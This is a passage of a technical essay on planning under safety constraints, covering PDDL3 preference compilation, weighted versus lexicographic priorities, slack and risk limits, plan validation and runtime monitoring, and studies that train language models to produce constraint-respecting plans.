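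One of HPlan-P's heuristics weighs a preference's penalty against the effort of satisfying it. It builds a series of simplified states in which facts never become false, and discounts improvements that appear later in the series. Suppose the robot could satisfy a preference with a penalty of 10 after one step and another with a penalty of 12 after three, and the discount factor is 0.5. The planner starts from the total penalty of 22, subtracts the full 10 for the first preference and 12 × 0.5² = 3 for the second, and gets an estimate of 9.

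This is good guidance for preferences that require the plan to achieve something, but it is less useful for prohibitions. Facts never become false in the simplified states, so an `always` preference that has not yet been violated still looks satisfied, even if every way of reaching the goal would violate it.

*On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) extends Keyder and Geffner's method to `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before` and `sometime-after`. Its compiler adds a "violated" fact for each preference. Like TCORE, it works out which actions can affect each condition, but it records violations where TCORE blocks them. Driving into the ward, for example, gets the effect "if a canister is on board, the ward rule is violated". At the end of the plan, the planner must incur the penalty for every preference marked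 as violated.

A second loaded drive changes nothing because the fact "violated" is already true, so the compiled problem penalizes only the first breach, as the original does. If an `always` preference is false in the initial state, the compiler removes the preference and adds its penalty to the cost of every plan.

### Results in 2006 and later

The 2006 competition had three categories for preferences: simple (about the final state), qualitative (about the trajectory), and complex (about the trajectory, but also involving time and numbers). SGPlan5 took all 16 first places, according to Gerevini's presentation. HPlan-P came second in all five qualitative domains. MIPS-XXL and YochanPS each took four second places for simple preferences, and MIPS-XXL took another three for complex ones.

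SGPlan5 also won the competition's other categories for planners that don't guarantee optimal plans. Baier and colleagues therefore suspect that it succeeded because it divided problems into parts, not because it handled preferences better. In Keyder and Geffner's later tests, SGPlan found the best plan for only 10 of 110 problems.

Percassi and Gerevini compared LPRPG-P, which supports preferences directly, with several classical planners running on compiled problems. They used all 100 qualitative-preference problems from 2006, with 30 minutes and 8 GB for each. A planner's score on a problem is the lowest known cost divided by the cost of its own plan, so the maximum is 1. They also rescored the plans by counting only one kind of preference at a time.

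| Preferences counted | Maximum score | Best planner with compilation | LPRPG-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 78.5 | 69.8 |
| `always` | 100 | 88.9 | 52.5 |
| `at-most-once` | 80 | 74.2 | 47.1 |
| `sometime-before` | 80 | 75.6 | 45.1 |
| `sometime` | 60 | 44.3 | 41.4 |
| Soft goals | 80 | 68.2 | 70.5 |

Compilation did best on the kinds of preference that resemble safety rules. But the score exaggerates the difference, because a plan that breaks even one `always` preference scores 0 if the best known plan breaks none. LPRPG-P still did much better in the travelling purchaser domain, which has many soft goals. It scored 18.7 out of 20 there, against 8.3 for the compilation planner with the highest overall score.

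Percassi and Gerevini also tested optimal planning on smaller versions of the problems. With their compilation, a search without a heuristic solved 57% of the Storage problems, compared with a reported 25% for an automaton-based compilation from 2018. The two sets of problems were different random samples drawn by the same method, so the comparison is only approximate.

The large differences on `always` preferences had little effect on the overall scores, because the competition's metrics penalized missed soft goals more heavily. In one purchaser problem, the penalty for letting two trucks meet at a market is 2, while the penalty for storing too little of a product is at least 8. A planner that follows such a metric will break the `always` preference whenever that helps it store more goods. The results therefore show how well planners trade preferences against one another, but provide little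 evidence of how well they would protect a condition whose penalty was meant to outweigh everything else.

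## Strict priority or weighted penalties

A penalty protects a condition only when breaking it would save less than the penalty. A designer who wants patients' safety to outweigh any saving can give the ward rule strict priority instead. The planner then minimizes violations first and uses cost only to break ties. This order is called lexicographic because a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only when their first letters match.

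Let V(p) be the number of violations in plan p, and C(p) its cost. The designer can choose between three rules:

- hard constraint: minimise C(p) among plans with V(p) = 0;
- lexicographic order: prefer p to q if V(p) < V(q), or if V(p) = V(q) and C(p) < C(q);
- weighted sum: minimise C(p) + w × V(p), where w is the penalty.

For one canister, the ward plan costs 4 and the yard plan costs 6. Suppose the gate sometimes jams, which raises the cost of opening it from 1 to 21 and the cost of the yard plan to 26. On other days the yard is closed.

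| Situation | Hard constraint | Lexicographic order | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate works | Yard | Yard | Yard | Yard |
| Gate jams | Yard | Yard | **Ward** | Yard |
| Yard closed | No plan | Ward | Ward | Ward |

With a weighted sum, the planner sends the canister through the ward whenever 4 + w is less than the cost of the yard plan. This happens when the penalty w is below 2 while the gate works, or below 22 when it jams. With a penalty of 5, the planner therefore avoids the ward only while the gate works, although nobody has decided that the patients matter less when it jams.

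### Refusing, choosing the least bad plan, or trading

When the yard is closed, the hard constraint leaves the robot without a plan, so a person has to decide what happens next. Under lexicographic order, the robot goes through the ward without asking anyone. A hard constraint is the better choice when someone is available to decide and waiting does little harm. A car that is about to hit something can't wait for a person to decide, so it needs a rule that ranks every plan it still has.

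Lexicographic order can also produce a refusal if the designer includes delivery in the ranking, with violations first, undelivered canisters second and cost third. When the yard is closed, staying in the store ranks above the ward plan because staying causes no violations. When the gate jams, the robot still delivers through the yard.

The case for a weighted sum is that people do trade safety against other things. If opening the jammed gate took 10,000 actions, a robot that gave safety strict priority would keep working at the gate while every other delivery waited. A penalty also makes the exchange rate explicit, so others can challenge it. With a penalty of 30, the designer accepts up to 30 extra actions to prevent one exposure.

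### When a large penalty is enough

A large enough penalty can reproduce lexicographic order. Suppose every plan that the planner needs to consider costs at least 0 and less than some bound U, and the penalty w is above U. Take two plans with V(p) < V(q). Violations are whole numbers, so V(q) is at least V(p) + 1. Therefore

C(p) + w × V(p) < U + w × V(p) < w × (V(p) + 1) ≤ w × V(q) ≤ C(q) + w × V(q).

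The plan with fewer violations has the lower total. If V(p) = V(q), the penalties are equal, so the lower-cost plan has the lower total. The weighted sum therefore ranks every pair of these plans as lexicographic order does.

The designer can sometimes find U by counting states. The planner can cut out any loop that returns to an earlier state, so it only needs to consider plans without repeated states. The hospital model has 4 positions for the robot, 3 places for the canister and 2 settings of the gate, for 24 combinations. An extra fact that records whether the robot has broken the ward rule doubles this to 48. A plan without repeats then has at most 47 actions, so if every action costs 1, a penalty of 49 is safely above the bound of 48.

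### Where large penalties fail

The number of possible states doubles with each added fact. For a model with 60 facts, the same argument gives a bound of 2⁶⁰, more than a billion billion. A tighter bound requires knowledge of the particular problem and can become wrong when costs change. If opening the jammed gate cost 100, the yard plan would cost 105, and a penalty of 49 would no longer be enough to protect the patients.

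Gerevini and Long acknowledge that a weight meant to give a constraint priority must exceed any possible cost, which may be impossible to determine. They suggest a metric that keeps the cost term below 1:

```
(:metric minimize (+ (is-violated C)
                     (- 1 (/ 1 (total-time)))))
```

The yard plan scores 0.83 when the gate works and 0.96 if it takes 26 time units, while the ward plan scores 1.75. Saving time can't make up for a violation as long as every plan takes at least one time unit. A plan that broke the rule but took half a unit would score 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is better than the yard plan's score. Replacing `(total-time)` with `(+ 1 (total-time))` corrects this. The metric is also nonlinear, so Keyder and Geffner's translation into a sum of action costs doesn't apply to it.

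Very large weights cause rounding errors. The standard 64-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number only up to 2⁵³, or about 9 million billion. With a penalty of 2⁶⁰, the totals 2⁶⁰ + 4 and 2⁶⁰ + 6 round to the same number. If every available plan breaks the rule once, the planner can no longer distinguish short plans from long ones by their total cost.

Weights grow quickly as priority levels are added. Camacho and colleagues mention a home robot that should cook dinner, wash the dishes and do the laundry before its battery dies, with dinner the most critical task and dishes the next. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the robot would skip dinner if that let it do the other two tasks, which are together worth 5. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 prevent this. In general, each weight must exceed the largest possible total of everything below it. If plan costs stay below 1,000 and each level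 can have up to nine violations, the weights can be 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on. With fourteen levels, the largest weight is beyond the range in which 64-bit floating-point numbers represent every integer exactly.

The equivalence also assumes that the planner finds the best plan. In the earlier two-canister problem with a separate penalty for each canister, sending one by each route gives a total of 12 + w, and sending both through the ward gives 10 + 2w. The larger total is less than twice the smaller for every positive w. A planner that guarantees a total within a factor of two of the optimum could therefore return a plan that exposes the patients twice, however large the penalty.

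A planner can avoid large weights by working in two stages. It first finds the minimum number of violations, then minimises cost with that number as a hard limit. The first stage requires a proof that no plan has fewer violations, which is as hard as the proofs of unsolvability described earlier. If time runs out, the planner can at least report that it hasn't established the minimum.

### Why PDDL3 uses weights

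Gerevini and Long considered expressing priorities without numbers but chose weights as a simple first attempt. The competition needed an unambiguous way to rank plans, which a numerical metric provides for any set of preferences. They left qualitative priorities to later versions of the language.

Tran Cao Son and Enrico Pontelli published a full account of their preference language in 2006. The user lists temporal formulas in order of importance. To compare two plans, a program finds the first formula that only one of them satisfies, and that plan wins. This ordering is lexicographic and uses no weights. The user can also combine two lists with "and", so that a plan must be better on both to win. If each plan is better on one list, neither wins. A hospital might then accept either plan, but competition judges would have no basis for giving one a higher score.

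### Breaking the least important rules

Robots in traffic often can't obey every rule. For example, a car may have to leave its lane to pass a parked vehicle. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues give each LTL formula a reward and look for the trajectory with the highest total reward. A robot might satisfy any of the 2ⁿ subsets of n formulas, but their algorithm needs only one search instead of one per subset.

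Earlier work instead puts the formulas in a strict order and finds the largest m for which the robot can satisfy the first m. This is harsher than lexicographic order because the robot gets no credit for satisfying the third formula if the second is impossible.

In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (2013), Tůmová, Hall and colleagues consider a robot with a task to fulfil and safety rules to obey. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) extends the approach to continuous movement, for tasks that require breaking some safety rules. The algorithm selects which rules to break and minimises the level of unsafety. In a test, an autonomous golf cart overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to its own lane. The best path without road rules would have cut through the oncoming lane.

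In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates a requirement. For a speed limit, the measure might be the time spent above the limit, and for collisions, the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a partial ranking. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranking rule less.

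If the rulebook ranks all its rules in a single line, the result is a lexicographic order. But the designer can leave some pairs of rules unranked. In one example, the car can pass close to an obstacle or leave its lane to keep a safe distance. If the rulebook doesn't rank clearance against lane keeping, neither trajectory is better. Developers have to settle such cases before the car drives, because its planner needs a complete ranking.

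Rulebooks do not define infeasibility, because a moving car must do something even if every outcome is bad. The designer may also add weights by merging rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey, similarly defines a prioritized safety specification in which each rule has both a priority level and a weight. A hospital could use weights to trade noise against delay while giving both a lower priority than exposure to chemicals.

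The choice of what to rank matters as much as the order. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. They give avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding other collisions, so the car hits the obstacle. On its own, this ranking would also make the car accept a severe collision that is someone else's fault in order to avoid a slight one that is its own. A designer can prevent this by ranking injury above fault.

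Measuring violations finely can also give a high-ranking rule too much influence. A trajectory that breaks the speed limit for 3.00 seconds is preferred to one that breaks it for 3.01 seconds, regardless of how they compare on lower-ranking rules. Lower-ranking rules affect the choice mainly because most trajectories score exactly zero on most of the rules above them.

### When the harm is only possible

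If an action can have several outcomes, a plan has a probability of violating a rule, and two plans rarely have exactly the same probability. A planner that uses strict priority will therefore give up any amount of task value for a tiny reduction in risk.

Suppose a patient occasionally wanders into the hospital yard. If the robot leaves the store immediately, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting someone while carrying a canister. Each step of waiting halves that chance and adds 1 to the plan's cost. With a penalty of 10,000 for an encounter, the totals are as follows.

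| Steps of waiting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the plan | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Expected penalty | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 10.5 | **10.25** | 10.625 |

Under the weighted sum, the robot waits three steps. Under strict priority, waiting one more step always improves the plan, so there is no best plan. If the model allows at most 20 waiting steps, the robot uses all 20 to reduce the risk to about one in a billion. If delivery also ranks below safety, the robot never leaves the store, because every trip carries some risk.

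No single penalty reproduces strict priority here for every length of wait. The earlier proof relied on violations differing by at least 1. If two probabilities differ by only ε, the penalty may have to be as large as U/ε, and ε can be arbitrarily small.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) trace this to continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory. It requires that, for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad one be exactly as attractive as the middling one. Their "Safety First" axiom contradicts continuity by ranking any chance of a critically unsafe outcome below every safe alternative. They prove that an agent that accepts Safety First and the remaining axioms must rank options by their probability of safety and use expected utility only to break ties. No single numerical reward can represent such preferences.

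The result concerns preferences that apply in every environment. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For instance, a finite model has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them. They also acknowledge that strict priority suits only objectives that allow no trade-offs, and such objectives may be less common in practice.

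### Slack

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider a strict order too rigid when a minimal risk would bring a large saving. They work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. They allow slack, the amount by which the agent may fall short of the best value of one objective in order to improve the next. A robot that doesn't choose at random would wait for four steps if it had 20 steps of waiting available and a slack of 1 in 10,000.

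Their algorithm gives each decision a small share of the slack. If the total slack is δ and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of each later step, one decision may lose at most η = (1 − γ)δ. Over the whole future, the losses add up to at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ.

With a slack of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, each decision may lose at most 1.

The order of objectives can also depend on the state. Wray and colleagues' example is a car that can drive itself on main roads. While the driver is alert, the planner minimises travel time, with 10 seconds of slack to favour those roads. Once the driver is tired, it puts avoiding fatigue first. They prove that fixed weights can't always reproduce such an order. In their counterexample, the first objective must have exactly one third of the total weight for one pair of states and two thirds for another.

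On maps of ten cities, their algorithm for strict priority with slack took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum on the same processor, so strict priority with slack needn't be much slower to compute. The test didn't measure protection from rare harms, since its two objectives were time and fatigue.

Dividing the slack between decisions is cautious, because the agent can't save an unused share for a later decision that needs more. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, point out that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. They instead apply the slack once, to the expected value from the initial state. They first find the best value of the top objective, then optimise each later objective in turn while keeping the earlier ones within their slack.

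Slack can also improve safety when the task has priority. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) use it to reduce side effects that the designer left out of the model. The agent learns a penalty for these effects from feedback, and the slack determines how much task performance it may give up to avoid them.

### Limits on risk and the prices they imply

In a constrained MDP, the designer limits the expected harm, and the planner minimises cost within that limit. Suppose the hospital allows an average of 0.3 exposures per delivery. The optimal policy sends the robot through the ward on a random 30% of deliveries, at an average cost of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4.

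A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, connects this limit to a penalty. It adds a charge of λ for each exposure above the limit and a credit for staying below it:

C + λ × (V − 0.3)

Here C and V are the expected cost and the expected number of exposures. The total is 6 − 0.3λ for the yard plan and 4 + 0.7λ for the ward plan. These are equal when λ = 2, the same threshold as in the deterministic problem. The robot always uses the ward when the penalty is lower and the yard when it is higher. At λ = 2, every mixture of the two plans has the same total, so the penalty alone can't make the robot use the ward 30% of the time.

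The multiplier also measures how many actions the planner would save for each additional exposure the limit allowed. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 saves 0.2 actions per delivery, or 2 per additional exposure. Under a fixed limit, the multiplier can change. When the gate jams, it rises to 22, while the average number of exposures stays at 0.3. A designer who sets a penalty instead fixes how many extra actions avoiding an exposure is worth, and the number of exposures then changes with the circumstances.

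The random choice may be hard to defend to the patients in the ward. Miura and colleagues show that slack has the same problem when it applies to the expected value from the initial state, because the best policy may then have to randomise. They also cite a 2015 proof by Luis Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein that finding the best policy without randomisation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under strict priority without slack, some policy that doesn't randomise is optimal from every initial state. However, their theorem requires every objective to discount the future, and their safety-first model doesn't discount the probability of harm.

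Slack and limits differ most when every available policy is dangerous. If the lowest possible risk is 30%, a slack of 1 in 10,000 still allows the robot a policy with a risk of up to 30.01%, while a limit of 1 in 10,000 rules out every policy. The hospital can start with the limit and have the robot call someone when no policy meets it. The planner can then use lexicographic order to find the policy with the lowest risk, for that person to approve or reject.

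## Checking plans and executions against constraints

The planners and compilers described so far are meant to produce only plans that satisfy the hard constraints. Other plans, such as those written by a technician or generated by a language model, come with no such guarantee. A separate program can validate such a plan before the robot moves, or monitor the robot while it carries the plan out.

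### Validating a plan before execution

The validator VAL takes a domain file, a problem file and one or more plans, according to King's College London. It first checks that the files are well formed and that every action in each plan refers to objects of the right type. Then it simulates each plan from the initial state. At each happening it tests the preconditions and applies the effects, and after the last one it tests the goal. Howey and colleagues report that VAL checked several thousand plans for the 2002 planning competition.

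A validator can test trajectory constraints during the same simulation. It checks each constraint in every state and records the information about earlier states that these checks require, much as a compiler's monitoring atoms do.

Checking a plan takes little computation because the validator follows a single trajectory. A 14-action plan has 15 states, so checking three constraints in each takes 45 tests. A planner that tried every sequence of 14 actions, with three possible actions in each state, would have to examine 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, sequences. Good planners avoid most of them, but all known planning algorithms still take exponential time in the worst case. Checking time grows with the length of the plan, so it becomes a problem only when the plan is extremely long.

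When a plan fails, VAL can also report what would have to change. If a plan sends the robot into the yard without opening the gate, VAL's advice is to make "gate open" true before the drive. It doesn't identify which action to add or check whether that action would interfere with a later step. Howey and colleagues point out that finding a full repair is, in the worst case, as hard as planning.

How far an accepted plan can be trusted depends on the validator and its settings. VAL has an option to assume that an invariant holds if it is too complex to verify, so a designer who uses this option has to check that invariant herself. VAL's developers also list "significant bug fixes" in a version from July 2010, eight years after the program was first used in a competition.

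### Verdicts during execution

Validation covers only the trajectory that the model predicts. To find out what the robot actually does, the hospital needs a monitor, which reads each new state as it occurs. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts for a formula after a finite sequence of states:

- violated for good, if no continuation satisfies the formula;
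- satisfied for good, if every continuation satisfies it;
- undecided, in all other cases.

The table gives the verdicts for the two plans that deliver one canister.

| Formula | Ward plan | Yard plan |
|---|---|---|
| □¬(robot in ward ∧ canister on board) | **Violated for good in s₂** | Undecided throughout |
| ◇(canister in lab) | Satisfied for good in s₄ | Satisfied for good in s₆ |
| (robot not in yard) W (gate open) | Undecided throughout | Satisfied for good in s₂ |
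| □(gate open → ◇ gate closed) | Undecided throughout | Undecided throughout |

While the robot is still running, a monitor can never confirm that the robot will obey the ban on canisters in the ward, because the next state might break it. No finite sequence of states can confirm or refute the last formula, because even a gate left open for a week could still be closed later. With a deadline of two steps, the monitor would report a violation if the gate were still open in the second state after the opening.

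Bauer and colleagues build the smallest deterministic automaton that gives these verdicts and prove that it gives each one as early as possible. Unlike progression, this monitor immediately detects that ◇(gate open ∧ gate closed) is impossible. In their tests on a well-known collection of specification patterns, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions. The monitor needs no model of the system it observes, which makes it suitable for monitoring a language model whose choices nobody can predict.

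### Reports that come too late

A monitor that reports violations as early as possible can still report them too late. In the ward plan, it reports the violation in s₂, when the canister is already among the patients.

One remedy is to test each action before the robot performs it. The program applies the action's modelled effects to the current state, gives the predicted state to a copy of the monitor, and blocks the action if the verdict is "violated for good". This stops the loaded drive into the ward, but not a loaded drive into the small room whose only exit leads to the ward. To stop that too, the program would have to block any action that takes the robot out of its winning region.

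If nobody has a reliable model of the agent, a monitor can still estimate the risk of a violation. *ProbGuard* (Poskitt, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts violations with a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next state. The monitor does not depend on any assumption about how the agent chooses its actions. Someone still has to set the risk threshold at which the monitor intervenes. Lowering it stops more harmful actions but also more harmless ones.

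*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) instead restricts what a language model can generate. Its system, Agent-C, translates a developer's temporal rules into logical formulas and enforces them as the model generates each action. The paper reports that every run conformed to the rules across several benchmarks and model sizes.

### Training language models to respect constraints

*SafeGen-LLM*, published in February 2026, tests whether training can teach language models to obey PDDL3's hard constraints. The researchers wrote constraints for four domains:

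- In Blocksworld, one block must be on the table before another is.
- In Ferry, the boat must visit certain places before it delivers each car.
- In Grippers, a robot must never use one of its two grippers.
- In Spanner, a worker must tighten nuts in a given order and enter the tool shed at most once.

They used the planner OPTIC to solve the constrained problems and kept only plans that VAL accepted. The paper's main text gives 1,000 training problems per domain, but its appendix gives 500. The test set has 50 further problems per domain, all small. The Blocksworld problems, for example, have three to six blocks.

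Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the accepted plans. In the second, it wrote eight plans for each problem, and a program scored them using VAL's output. Training then made the model more likely to produce the plans that scored above the average of the eight.

| Result of the check | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan | 1 |
| Goal not reached | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Precondition violated | −0.6 to −0.3 |
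| Safety constraint violated | −0.9 to −0.6 |
| Plan unreadable | −1 |

For the two kinds of violation, the reward depends on how far the plan gets before its first failure, relative to the length of a known valid plan. The ward plan breaks the ban at its second step, and the valid yard plan has six steps, so the ward plan would score −0.9 + 0.3 × 2/6 = −0.8. The researchers intended every precondition violation to score below every plan that only misses its goal, but their published ranges overlap. A plan that violates a precondition at the end scores close to −0.3, while a safe plan that achieves none of its goals scores −0.4.

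The next table averages the results over the four domains for two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-8B.

| Model and stage | Valid | Safety constraint violated | Precondition violated | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 1% | 11.5% | 60% | 27.5% |
| After the first stage | 87% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| After both stages | 95.5% | 0.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-8B, untrained | 0% | 4% | 40.5% | 55.5% |
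| After the first stage | 72% | 6.5% | 18% | 3.5% |
| After both stages | 85.5% | 2% | 11% | 1.5% |

Training clearly helped on new problems from the same domains. The paper's claim to beat "frontier proprietary baselines" has much weaker support. The only proprietary model tested on these problems was GPT-5 Nano, the smallest in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and it received no training or examples. It solved 18% of the problems in Blocksworld, 20% in Ferry and 94% in Grippers. In a separate test of 96 larger problems, the full-sized GPT-5.2 solved them all. The researchers say that problems of this size exceed the capacity of their trained models.

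### How low violation rates can mislead

A low rate of safety violations may only mean that plans fail for other reasons first. In *SafeGen-LLM*, the checks count a safety violation only if it occurs before the plan's first failed precondition. The effect is clearer in *SLoSa*, an October 2026 follow-up by an overlapping team, where only 0.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans and none of Claude Sonnet 5's counted as safety violations. But 73% and 55.5% of their plans, respectively, violated a precondition, so the verifier never tested those plans against the constraints. Only 26.5% and 31% were valid. The models also had to write their plans without intermediate reasoning, so these figures probably underestimate what the models can do.

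A better measure is the share of executable, goal-reaching plans that break a constraint. *SLoSa* reports it for three versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on equally large sets of plans. The version trained on problems without constraints reached the goal in 35 of 200 tests, and 28 of those plans broke a constraint. Another version, trained only on problems whose constraint ruled out the first plan a planner had found, reached the goal in 119 tests, and one of those plans broke a constraint. The training examples therefore have to include constraints that change the plan.

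The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) judges agents both by whether individual actions comply with the rules and by a "safe success rate" for whole tasks. It calls any temporal formula over a plan a safety property, even those such as ◇(canister in lab) that are usually called liveness properties.

*LexiCon* measures how language models' planning performance changes as constraints are added. It describes PDDL3 problems in plain English, gives them to the models, and validates the answers on a compiled version of each problem. In Blocksworld, OpenAI's o3 found an optimal plan for 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. The problem generator picks constraints that lengthen the shortest plan, so the decline partly reflects longer plans. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Some failures were unrelated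 to the constraints. In one, o3 tried to pick up a box that the agent wasn't facing.

If a validator rejects a plan, it can return the error to the model, which then generates another plan. With this loop, the trained Qwen3-14B in *SafeGen-LLM* reached 97.5% success, compared with 25% for the untrained model. Because the loop passes on only accepted plans, the remaining failures leave the robot without a plan rather than with a forbidden one. The validator provides this guarantee, while training mainly reduces how often the robot is left without a plan.

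### Translating rules from natural language

In the *SafeGen-LLM* and *LexiCon* tests, each rule began as a formula and was turned into English with fixed templates, so the validator always had the right formula. Still, when the trained Qwen3-14B received the problems in English instead of PDDL, its success rate fell from 95.5% to 84%, and the number of plans that broke a constraint rose from 1 to 8 out of 200. The model was trained only on PDDL, which may explain part of the difference.

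A hospital would start with the English rule and need to translate it into a formula. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that language models can generate such specifications from written policies. But in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found that adding a one-sentence constraint to standard planning problems consistently halved the performance of four reasoning models. The models either wrote the plan directly or translated the problem into one of four formal languages. Because the result covers both tasks, it doesn't show how many rules the models mistranslated.

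A mistranslated rule is dangerous because every later check will enforce the wrong rule. The designer can test a translation by running a validator on a few plans that she has already judged herself. If the hospital's rule is "don't leave the gate open", for example, the validator should accept the yard plan and reject a plan in which the robot delivers the canister before driving back to close the gate.

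| Translation | Yard plan | Gate closed only after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| `always (not (open gate))` | Rejected | Rejected |
| `at end (not (open gate))` | Accepted | Accepted |
| `always-within 2 (open gate) (not (open gate))` | Accepted | Rejected |

Only the last translation gives the verdicts she wants. This test is quick and doesn't require her to read temporal logic, but it catches only mistakes that change the verdict on at least one of her examples.

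### Models and sensors

Even with the right formula, a validator's verdict depends on the planning model. In *SLoSa*'experiment with a robot arm, a vision-language model converted photographs and written instructions into PDDL3 problems. Two versions of the planner had 30 trials each. The verifier accepted 17 plans from one and 19 from the other, but the arm completed only 13 and 14 of them. The other nine accepted plans failed because the arm placed a block too inaccurately or the stack grew beyond its reach. *SLoSa* didn't evaluate perception errors. If the vision-language model had overlooked a block or misread a rule, the verifier would have checked the plan against the wrong problem.

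A monitor can catch some of the model's errors. For example, the action "follow the nurse" is modelled wrongly and can lead a loaded robot into the ward. A monitor that reads the robot's position from a sensor would report the violation once the robot was there, but a monitor that takes the position from the model's predictions would miss the violation, as the validator would.

Faulty or infrequent sensor readings can also cause the monitor to miss a violation. If the robot detects canisters by weight and the scale is stuck at zero, the verdict on the ban stays "undecided" while the robot carries a canister past the patients. If the monitor reads the robot's position every ten seconds and the robot crosses the ward in eight, it may miss the crossing. A detector in the ward's doorway that recognises canisters directly would catch the canister in both cases, but only once it had reached the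 door.
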